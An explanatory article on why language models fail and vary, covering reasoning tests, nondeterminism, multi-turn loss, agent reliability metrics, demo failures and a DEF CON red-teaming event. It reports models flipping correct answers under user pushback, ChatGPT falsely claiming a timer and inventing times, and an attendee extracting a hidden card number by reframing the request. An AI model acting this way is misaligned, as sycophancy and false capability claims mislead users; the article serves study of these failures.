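| 1 to 8 | 15 | GPT-5 (7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
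| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |

The same test put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that.

A model's explanation sometimes contained the fact that should have changed its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the owner might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, then recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that models answering their questions about scientists had often learned the deciding fact but didn't use it.

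Li and colleagues gave seven open models the car wash question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with a question about going to a coffee shop. Whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop depends on how far away it is, but distance should make no difference for the car wash because the car has to be there. Yet in every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both questions. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving.

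At 100 metres, that shift was too small to make six of the seven models prefer driving. They switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. It got the answer right without treating the car's location as decisive. The same model was right in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, which used a different wording and asked for reasons. A model that passes one test may therefore fail a slightly different one.

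Newer models still fail on questions of this kind. Li and colleagues tested the July 2026 versions of ten models on 100 scenarios, running each scenario seven times. In scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of runs and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, and the models gave the answer "drive" in an average of only 46% of runs. Such variations are more informative than the original viral question, because developers may have trained their models on the original.

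On Wu and colleagues' set of impossible requests, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 14.4%. GLM-5.1 detected the problem but complied with the request on 44% of the questions. These figures overstate how often users would see such failures, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had already failed. Neither group tested Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

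Instructions in the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers correctly. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question correctly in none of 20 runs, but was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with those instructions alone. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts of the kind a company might use, the model was right in 0% of 20 runs with one and 30% of 20 runs with the other, so a fix that works in a demonstration can fail in a product.

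### When a small change should matter

A model that says "drive" may have learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. Li and colleagues checked this with small edits that reverse the right answer. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need to bring the car, so walking is now sensible. Another pair of prompts differs only in whether the object is a "couch" or a "lamp". A person can carry a lamp but not a couch, so the better choice changes too.

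The table shows how often models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, both when a hidden requirement made it necessary and after the edit removed that requirement. The difference between the two rates is 100 points for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the requirement.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
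| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18% of runs it applied one that wasn't there. A tester who counted every changed answer as brittleness would have counted its failure to respond to the edit as a strength. The same problem affects instructions that seem to fix the car wash failure. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, including one that broke the goal into steps, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved the difference. The others may make a model more cautious in general without helping it notice when caution is needed.

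Some rewordings are harder to judge because they change what a listener would assume rather than the literal meaning. For example, a user might write "I'm thinking of getting my car washed" instead of "I want to wash my car". Some listeners would still assume the owner is taking the car along, but others would imagine a first visit to ask about prices, for which walking makes sense. A model that switches its answer from "drive" to "walk" could be brittle or could be responding sensibly to a hint.

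The definition of brittleness covers this case only if "should not matter" refers to what reasonable people would understand. The number of changed words doesn't determine whether the meaning changed, since replacing the single word "couch" with "lamp" can change it and a complete rewrite can keep it. A tester can settle many cases by showing the two versions to separate groups of people. A model that regularly switches its answer is brittle if both groups give the same answer, but it should switch if they give opposite answers. If people disagree among themselves about either version, the pair can't show brittleness.

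Li and colleagues used a similar check to select their scenarios. Five people judged each version, at least four had to agree on the best action, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. Only 100 of 141 candidates passed this and the other checks. The viral car wash question might have failed, because if each of five people had a 71.5% chance of saying "drive", as in Wunderlich's survey, at least four would agree on driving only about 56% of the time. Many people who said "walk" were probably careless, but the question doesn't specify where the car is, and asking "Should I walk or drive?" suggests that both are possible.

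Jo's experiment indicates that this ambiguity explains only some of the failures. When the prompt included details about the user's car, including where it was and whether it was parked, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0% to 30%, but it still recommended walking in most runs.

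## Different answers to the same question

In the car wash test, GPT-5 answered the same question correctly in seven of ten runs. Such differences can come from the random choice of tokens, from rounding in the arithmetic, or from changes to the model or prompt that the user can't see. They can also arise when a user questions an answer or reveals a task bit by bit.

### Temperature

The most obvious cause is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest scores. The program divides each token's score s by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

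pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …)

Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the likelier token has a probability of e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Lower temperatures widen its lead and higher ones narrow it:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

At temperature 1, two runs pick the same token 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If a reply contains five such choices, the runs match on all five about 8% of the time, compared with 31% at temperature 0.5. Most tokens in a real reply are more predictable than this, but one different token changes the text the model continues from.

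The formula fails at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually treats a setting of 0 as an instruction to always pick the highest-scoring token. The paper also points out that the "random" numbers are computed from a starting value, called a seed. Two copies of a model should produce the same text, even at a high temperature, if the seed, prompt, software and hardware are all the same. Some commercial services let developers set a seed, but promise only to try to repeat the result.

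### Rounding at temperature 0

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt even when it always picks the top token, because computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ after rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The order changes because companies process many users' prompts in batches to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the software splits long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

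In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, attributed most of the variation in answers to changes in server load, which change the batch size (quoted in Willison 2025). Many engineers had blamed parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order, but the company found that most individual calculations give identical results when repeated on the same batch.

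*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies, according to a summary on OpenAI's user forum. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, and then 992 runs continued one way and 8 another, according to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. Many of the 80 replies may give the same answer in different words.

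The researchers then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change was slower, with one job taking 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a faster version, with an average slowdown of about 34% instead of 62%, but still recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *CoRun* (2026) argues that calculations don't need to be independent of batch size in every case, and gets repeatable output by controlling how the server schedules requests.

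Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran text through a small model with half a billion parameters, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. In every case the two best scores had been less than 0.05 apart, so no token with a gap of 1, as in the temperature example, changed. But if each token in a 400-token reply had a 0.19% chance of changing, independently of the others, 53% of replies would contain at least one change.

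The number format also affects whether answers change. In a comparison of three formats, the top token changed at 320 positions with the coarsest and at none with the finest, which needs about twice the memory and computation. The researchers also trained models to widen the gap between their two highest scores. On school maths problems, this reduced the share of replies that changed with the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

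A tester can easily miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores didn't change at any batch size they tried with 512-token passages, but with 384-token passages the scores changed in batches of 8 and 16, though not 32.

### Changes the user can't see

A company can replace a model without changing its name in the app, or send similar requests to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a program called a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Hydari and Iqbal add that the prompt itself can change because of factors such as stored memories, new search results, the time of day and the list of available tools.

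Answers that differ because the model or its input changed aren't inconsistent in the strict sense. If a search finds a match preview on Saturday and the final score on Sunday, the model should give different answers about who won. To rule out such changes, a tester can use a dated snapshot of the model, switch off search and memory, and save the full prompt.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to repeat published experiments. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. They could rerun only five and didn't fully reproduce the results of any. Silent updates can't fully explain this, since most of the studies couldn't be rerun at all.

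### "Are you sure?"

A model may change its answer when a user replies "Are you sure?", even though the reply contains no new facts. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested this on ten models and seven tasks in their FlipFlop experiment. When challenged, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

Changing an answer can help if the first one was wrong, but a model that is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one when challenged will become less accurate if most of its answers were right. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then changes 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It loses 32 correct answers and gains at most 8, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 56% or less.

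SycEval, a 2025 study, tested how often GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed their answers to maths and medical questions to agree with a user's objection. They did so in 58.2% of cases, switching to a correct answer in 43.5% and to a wrong one in 14.7%. These are shares of all cases, so they don't show how often a model abandoned an answer that had been right. Some objections included a justification or a citation, which made them a stronger challenge than simply asking "Are you sure?".

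Post-training probably contributes to this behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one. Training on such ratings rewards a model for giving in. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may give in more or less often.

If a model apologizes and changes its answer when challenged, that is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Sampling alone might also have produced the new answer, so a tester should check how often the answer changes in new conversations without the challenge.

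### Tasks spread over several messages

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects models' answers. In one of their problems, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

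The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces in this way and had GPT-4o mini play the user. They tested 15 models, with ten runs for each version of a task, and produced more than 200,000 conversations. On average, scores were 39% lower when the information came in pieces over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on programming tasks fell from 97.4 to 68.1 out of 100. When the models got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

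Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers compared a good run (the 90th percentile) with a bad one (the 10th) for each instruction. The score for a good run fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on that first attempt even after the user supplied the real details.

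Lowering the temperature helped only when the model got the whole task at once. Setting it to 0 then reduced GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the information came in pieces, small differences in early replies could change later ones, and the gap stayed at around 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0.

Repeating all the earlier information in each message raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 65.3, and restating the whole task once at the end raised it to 76.6. Both scores were still below the 93.0 it got when the first message contained the whole task. The simulated conversations always ended with enough information to solve the task, so models may do worse in real ones. The underlying problem persists in newer models, since those Fan and colleagues tested in 2026 also repeated some of their own earlier mistakes.

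### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Inconsistency matters more when a model acts as well as writes. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as issuing refunds or editing files. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k runs:

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in every run (pass^k) = p^k

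An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it succeeds in all eight only 43% of the time. One success is enough for a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent handles eight customers, with nobody checking its decisions, needs all eight runs to succeed.

An average success rate doesn't determine how often an agent can repeat a success. Suppose an agent always completes nine of ten tasks and never completes the tenth. Its average is 90%, and it completes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. A company could give the tenth task to a person. If the agent instead completes each task in 90% of runs, the average is the same, but nobody knows in advance which run will fail. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves always,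 sometimes and never.

Measuring pass^k takes many trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, a common estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate for eight runs is 1/45, or 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass eight runs in a row 16.8% of the time (0.8⁸). The estimate is correct on average, but ten trials are far too few. A ninth success would have raised the estimate to 20%.

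Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. If p is the share of runs in which a task succeeded, its consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The average score was low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so agents running at higher temperatures may be even less consistent.

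Some failures are consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) compares 13 agents, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, on three attempts at each of its data analysis tasks. In a group of tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of the tasks. Failures in this group tended to recur, so running the agent again helped little. In another group, labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning that it got each task right either on all three attempts or on none.

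### Using disagreement to find invented answers

Inconsistency can also warn a user that a model is guessing. A model that has stored a fact tends to give the same answer in different words, while one that hasn't may spread its answers over many possibilities. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, puts answers with the same meaning in one group and calculates

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

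where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same, H is 0. If nine agree and one differs, H is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai form three groups, so H is 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. A program can flag any answer for which H exceeds a chosen limit, or reply "I don't know" instead. The check in the *Nature* experiment, where models abstained if their two answers disagreed, is a simple version of this.

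In the 2024 paper, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. A measure that treated different wordings as different answers scored 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps, but the method still misses many errors and flags some correct answers.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Li and Du (2026) say in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers, and that its judgements of whether two answers mean the same are unreliable. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups, which could help with pairs such as "1998" and "1 October 1998". They report steadier results, especially with few answers per question, but tested only short factual answers.

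Semantic entropy can't detect the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, where a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 whether they are true or false. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, because at temperature 0 a model gives almost the same invented answer every time, so there is little disagreement to measure.

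### When variation is wanted

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five identical runs and denies it in the other two. This is a fault even if the airline's policy could justify either decision, because customers in the same position get different treatment. A brainstorming tool, by contrast, is not much use if it offers the same ideas every time, and someone who asks for a second poem wants a different one.

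Even a tiny variation can matter when an agent acts on it. Hydari and Iqbal describe two database queries that differ by a few characters, one selecting "active" accounts and the other "active" and "pending" ones. If an agent sends bills to the accounts it finds, the second query would cause it to bill pending accounts too.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against making language models deterministic at all. The argument is good for creative work and for tests, where a single fixed answer can hide how uncertain the model was. It is weaker for refunds, where repeatable decisions are fairer to customers and easier to investigate. But a repeatable agent may still give every customer the same wrong decision. A company can let the agent's answers vary during testing, have a person settle the cases where they disagree, and then apply the same decision to every customer in the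 same position.

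## Demonstrations before an audience: what happened and what failed

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a product can work in every rehearsal and still fail on stage. But many public failures have other causes, and some organisers want the model to fail. At a product launch, the company wants to show that the product works. In an interview or a social media clip, someone outside the company may expose a weakness that nobody planned to show. At a hacking event or in a classroom, the organisers decide beforehand which weaknesses people should look for.

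### Wrong answers that presenters missed

Google introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 with an animated advertisement on Twitter. The prompt in the advertisement was a request for discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope that a parent could share with a nine-year-old (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). Bard gave three answers. In one, it said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope did that in 2004.

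This was a hallucination, because the claim sounded right but was false. NASA had announced in September 2022 that Webb had taken its first picture of a planet outside the solar system, so Bard may have turned "its first" into "the first". Reuters was the first to point out the error, two days after the launch. Some corrections were also wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard had credited Webb with discovering the first such planet, and that the first was actually discovered in 2004. But Bard's claim was about pictures, and astronomers had already discovered planets outside the solar system in the 1990s.

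Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell that Wednesday from $107.64 to $99.37, or 7.7%, a loss of more than $100 billion in market value, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). Reports of a 9% fall refer to the lowest price of the day. Many headlines attributed the fall to the telescope error alone, but The Irish Times' *Alphabet shares lose €93bn in value* (2023) also mentions a company event that failed to impress. The shares opened at $102.05, so about two-thirds of the fall had happened before regular trading began. The prices alone aren't enough to determine how much of the fall was caused by the error in the advertisement.

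On 7 February, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot to reporters at its headquarters. The searches were real, but Microsoft had recorded them the day before so that the audience wouldn't have to watch the presenter type, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*. The reporters didn't spot the errors in the chatbot's answers. Six days later, Dmitri Brereton, an independent search engine researcher, published a list of them. He hadn't set out to find mistakes, according to the South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*.

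Brereton found nothing wrong with the first three searches, which were about Mexican painters, a Super Bowl party and whether a small sofa would fit in a Honda. In later searches, Bing confused corded and cordless versions of a vacuum cleaner and left out relevant details about bars in Mexico City. The worst errors were in its summaries of financial reports from the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. It gave Gap an operating margin of 5.9%, a figure that does not appear in Gap's report.

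The invented margin was a hallucination that anyone could have caught by comparing the summary with the report. Bing left out details about the bars, which can make an answer less useful without making it false. Kelly, writing for CNN, also reports that Bing made up information about some products.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2024 when it announced SearchGPT, a prototype search tool. A video of about 30 seconds showed a search for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. The top result was An Appalachian Summer Festival, with dates from 29 July to 16 August. A journalist at *The Atlantic* called the box office and learned that the festival ran from 29 June to 27 July. The dates in the video were when the box office would be closed.

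The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, notes that the other results seemed correct, although one festival was in Asheville, about two hours away. The model took dates from the misdated festival's real schedule but attached them to the wrong event. A checker would have missed the error by only confirming that the dates appeared on the festival's website, without reading what they referred to. Fan and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale in their tests with web search, where models often made claims that the real sources they cited didn't support.

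OpenAI's announcement included praise from the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, one of its publishing partners. The Decoder reported the next day that OpenAI had acknowledged the error and described SearchGPT as an early prototype.

In all three cases the company had a recording and could have checked it before showing it. Recording removes the risk of a dropped connection, but it doesn't correct a false statement that everyone involved believes. It also allows editing, and Google acknowledged in December 2023 that it had shortened parts of a video of its Gemini model, according to Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023).

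### Failures that the whole room could see

At the launch of Google's Pixel 9 phones on 13 August 2024, product director David Citron told the audience that all the demonstrations were live. He photographed a poster for a Sabrina Carpenter concert and asked Gemini, the phone's assistant, to check whether his calendar was free when she played in San Francisco. The demonstration froze and showed an error message, and a second attempt also failed. About 100,000 people were watching on YouTube, according to NBC Bay Area.

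Citron appealed to the "demo spirits" and switched to another phone, and the third attempt worked, as Futurism reported. To answer, the system had to read the singer's name on the poster, find the date of the concert and look up that date in the calendar. The error message doesn't show which step failed, or whether the model had computed an answer. Gemini gave no false answer on stage, so this wasn't a hallucination. Two failures followed by a success show that the service was unreliable that morning, but switching phones changed more than one thing, so we can't tell from the success what caused the failures.

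Two demonstrations failed for different reasons on 17 September 2025, at a Meta launch event for its smart glasses, including a $799 model with a display in one lens. In the first, Jack Mancuso, a cook and online video maker, wore a pair of Meta's glasses and asked their "Live AI" assistant to help him make a Korean-inspired steak sauce. The assistant was supposed to watch through the camera and guide him from the beginning.

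When Mancuso asked what to do first, the assistant answered that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear. He asked again and got much the same answer. Tangermann (2025) describes how the assistant responded as if Mancuso were much further along than he was. The statement about the ingredients was a hallucination, because it described something that hadn't happened and that the camera couldn't have shown. Asking twice didn't help Mancuso because the answers were consistent, but the audience could see the unmixed ingredients in front of him.

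In the second failure, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to answer a WhatsApp video call from Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The call rang and the glasses announced it, but Zuckerberg couldn't accept it, and three more attempts failed. Connecting the call didn't require a model to write or recognise anything, so this was a fault in ordinary software.

Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*). Bosworth later gave different explanations in an Instagram Q&A. Mancuso's command to start Live AI also started it on the other Meta glasses in the building. Meta had sent all the Live AI traffic to a development server to keep the demonstration separate, and the extra glasses overloaded it. The rehearsal had gone well because fewer glasses were in the room.

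Bosworth traced the failed call to a "race condition", a bug that appears only when two events happen in an unlucky order. The display went to sleep just as the first call arrived, and the software then blocked that call and the later ones. According to UploadVR, he said he had tested video calls "a hundred times" without encountering the bug, which Meta has since fixed. If a bug affects one call in 1,000, independently of the others, a hundred test calls will all succeed about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

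An overloaded server explains a delay or a lost connection better than it explains a false description of the cooking. The overload might have left the model with too few images to identify what was on the table, but the assistant could then have prompted Mancuso to show the ingredients or reported that they weren't visible. Bosworth called the problems demo failures rather than product failures, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*. That is reasonable for the overload, which came from an unusual setup, but less convincing for the false description, because customers also have poor connections and the product should handle missing images without making up their contents.

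### A runner, a stopwatch and the head of OpenAI

In a 2026 video, a TikTok creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him while he ran a mile. A few seconds later, he told it to stop. ChatGPT replied that he had taken more than ten minutes, and it stood by that time when he objected. The host of the podcast *Mostly Human* showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, Altman laughed silently for several seconds and later estimated that ChatGPT would be able to do the task in about another year.

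Anyone watching the clip can tell that ten minutes haven't passed. ChatGPT made false claims about both the time and its ability to measure it. A language model receives tokens, which don't show how much time has passed unless the surrounding software adds a clock reading or gives the model access to a timer. ChatGPT had no measurement to report, so it probably gave a typical answer, since ten minutes is a believable time for an amateur to run a mile.

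Gizmodo describes a second video in which Husk asked ChatGPT whether it had a timer. It replied that keeping time was one of its basic abilities. Husk then played the clip of Altman admitting that it couldn't keep time, and ChatGPT said that some voice models might not be able to, but it could. He asked it to time another mile, said almost immediately that he had finished, and again got an invented time.

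In the experiments with "Are you sure?", models often abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. Here a model kept a wrong answer despite a much better reason to change it. So neither a chatbot's refusal to back down nor its willingness to apologise is a reliable sign of what it knows. Husk's videos don't show how often either happens, but if the app gives the model no clock, it can't time a run however often someone asks.

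### Why did the AI actress speak Cantonese?

Tilly Norwood is a computer-generated character that the British company Particle6 promotes as an "AI actress". In September 2026 an interactive version gave interviews to publicise the film *Misaligned*. Euronews' *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood suffers embarrassing glitch during now-viral interview* (2026) is one of many reports on its exchange with the broadcaster Piers Morgan and the actor Tom Conti.

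Conti asked whether the other performers in the film were real actors or computer-generated. According to NDTV's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Glitches, Starts Speaking Mandarin During Interview*, the character first replied that the film still involved real directors, writers and editors, which didn't answer the question. When Conti asked again, the character said the others were all "digital twins", began a sentence about the film being a hybrid production, stopped, and continued in Chinese. NDTV identified the language as Mandarin, but most reports call it Cantonese.

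When Morgan asked why, the character returned to English and apologised for "a little hiccup". Asked how often this happened, it replied "not often at all". Particle6 denied that anything had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Eline van der Velden, guessed that the character wanted to show off its languages, according to Mint's *Tilly Norwood sparks surprise on Piers Morgan show*. Michelle Waldron, a publicist for the company, told Forbes that the system had identified a word as Cantonese and switched languages to match, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha).

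The character's explanation is weak evidence, because a language model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer the same way it generates any other reply. "Crossed wires" and "hiccups" are common phrases in such explanations. Supporting its claim that these switches are rare would require a record of earlier conversations, and nothing in the reports suggests that it had one. Van der Velden presented her own account as a guess. It attributes a wish to the software but doesn't explain what triggered the change.

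Waldron's explanation is the most useful of the three because the company can test it. Voice systems often convert speech to text before a language model writes the reply, although some models process sound directly. If this system mistook a sound for Cantonese, the mistaken word should appear in its record of the conversation. Engineers could also play the same audio several times, with and without that sound. If the sound regularly caused the switch, the system was brittle, because a stray noise shouldn't change the language of an answer. If the language varied when the audio stayed the same, sampling could be the cause.

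Neither possibility makes the incident a hallucination, since switching to Cantonese doesn't make a true statement false. It isn't clearly inconsistency either, because answers in different languages can agree. Hindustan Times' *AI actress Tilly Norwood switches to Chinese mid-interview on Piers Morgan show* points out that the interview used a separate version called "Talking Tilly". According to Waldron, this version uses different tools from the one that acts, so the clip provides little evidence of how the character will perform in the film.

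### Two thousand people try to break chatbots

In August 2023, about 2,200 people attacked language models to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied the models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 tasks, and was not told which company's model they were using.

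The tasks ranged from getting a model to state a false sum to making it invent political facts or reveal a credit card number that the organisers had hidden in its instructions. Kennedy Mays, a student from Georgia, got a model to say that 9 + 10 = 21. At first the model gave this answer as part of an inside joke, but after several more messages it repeated the answer without mentioning the joke. Ben Bowman, a student from South Dakota, got the hidden number by telling the model that his name was the credit card number on file, then asking what his name was.

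These attacks exposed different weaknesses. Mays led the model into the false sum, much as a user's objection can lead it to change a correct answer. Bowman showed that a refusal can be brittle. The model was supposed to keep the number secret however anyone asked, but it revealed the number when he described the same request differently.

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, reported the results in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). Participants held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted roughly 15% of them as successful attacks. Among the attempts that participants submitted for judging, the success rate was about three-quarters for false sums and about 60% for false claims about geography. These rates can't be compared directly with the 15%, because people mostly submitted a conversation when they thought the attack had worked.

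These figures measure what motivated visitors achieved in 50 minutes against the models of 2023. They do not estimate how often ordinary users get false answers, since the participants were trying to cause them. Many participants may also have given up on a task that they could have completed in an afternoon.

The organisers learned that successful attacks often looked like ordinary use. Asking for a story, giving the model a role or claiming to be an expert could all work, so a filter that checks only for hostile wording would miss many attacks. A sincere question could also cause a bad answer if it contained a false assumption. But the models usually didn't become more extreme than the user, whereas the organisers expected some social media systems to do so.

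DEF CON's 2024 event required stronger evidence. Its 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted evaluations of its flaws. A panel paid those who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change, so participants had to explain what a surprising reply revealed about the model.

### Exercises in browsers and classrooms

Visitors to adversarial.js, a website by the programmer Kenny Song, can repeat an attack on an image classifier without installing anything. They choose a network trained on handwritten digits, road signs or small photographs, and run it on an unaltered image to see the label and its probability. They then pick a wrong label and an attack method, such as the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The page computes the altered image, and visitors run the network on it.

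This is a good test of brittleness because both images stay on the screen, so visitors can judge whether the difference should matter. They can also see when an attack fails. But the networks are small and the program has full access to their weights, so a method that works on the website may not fool a company's system. The printed photographs that Kurakin and colleagues showed to a phone app were a harder test for that reason.

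Google's Teachable Machine lets people train a classifier with their own webcam. A teacher might train it to distinguish an apple from a banana and then hold up a shoe. The classifier has only two labels, so it must split its probability between them, and sometimes it gives one of them high confidence. Pupils can easily see that the answer is wrong and why. The exercise shows why a confidence of 99% doesn't mean that the label is 99% likely to be correct.

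In an exercise that Blakeley Payne designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pupils use the same tool to train a classifier on many pictures of cats and fewer of dogs. They discover that it recognises dogs less well, then improve the training set and try again. If more varied pictures of dogs raise the accuracy on dogs, the pupils have evidence that the missing examples contributed to the problem.

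Hallucinations take longer to demonstrate in a classroom because students have to check facts. In 2023 C. W. Howell, who taught religious studies at Elon University in North Carolina, asked his students to generate an essay with ChatGPT and then grade it. All 63 essays contained false information, including invented quotations and sources, and misrepresented real sources. Many students had expected ChatGPT to be more reliable.

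That result counts essays with at least one error, so it doesn't mean that most of the sentences were false. It also comes from one course's assignments, using ChatGPT in early 2023. The exercise still works with newer models because students mainly look up the sources, and those who find no errors still learn something about the essay. But a teacher who promises that every essay will contain something made up may now be wrong.

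### Matching members of Congress with arrest photographs

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) planned a demonstration for lawmakers in July 2018. The ACLU used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The test, which cost $12.33, wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress.

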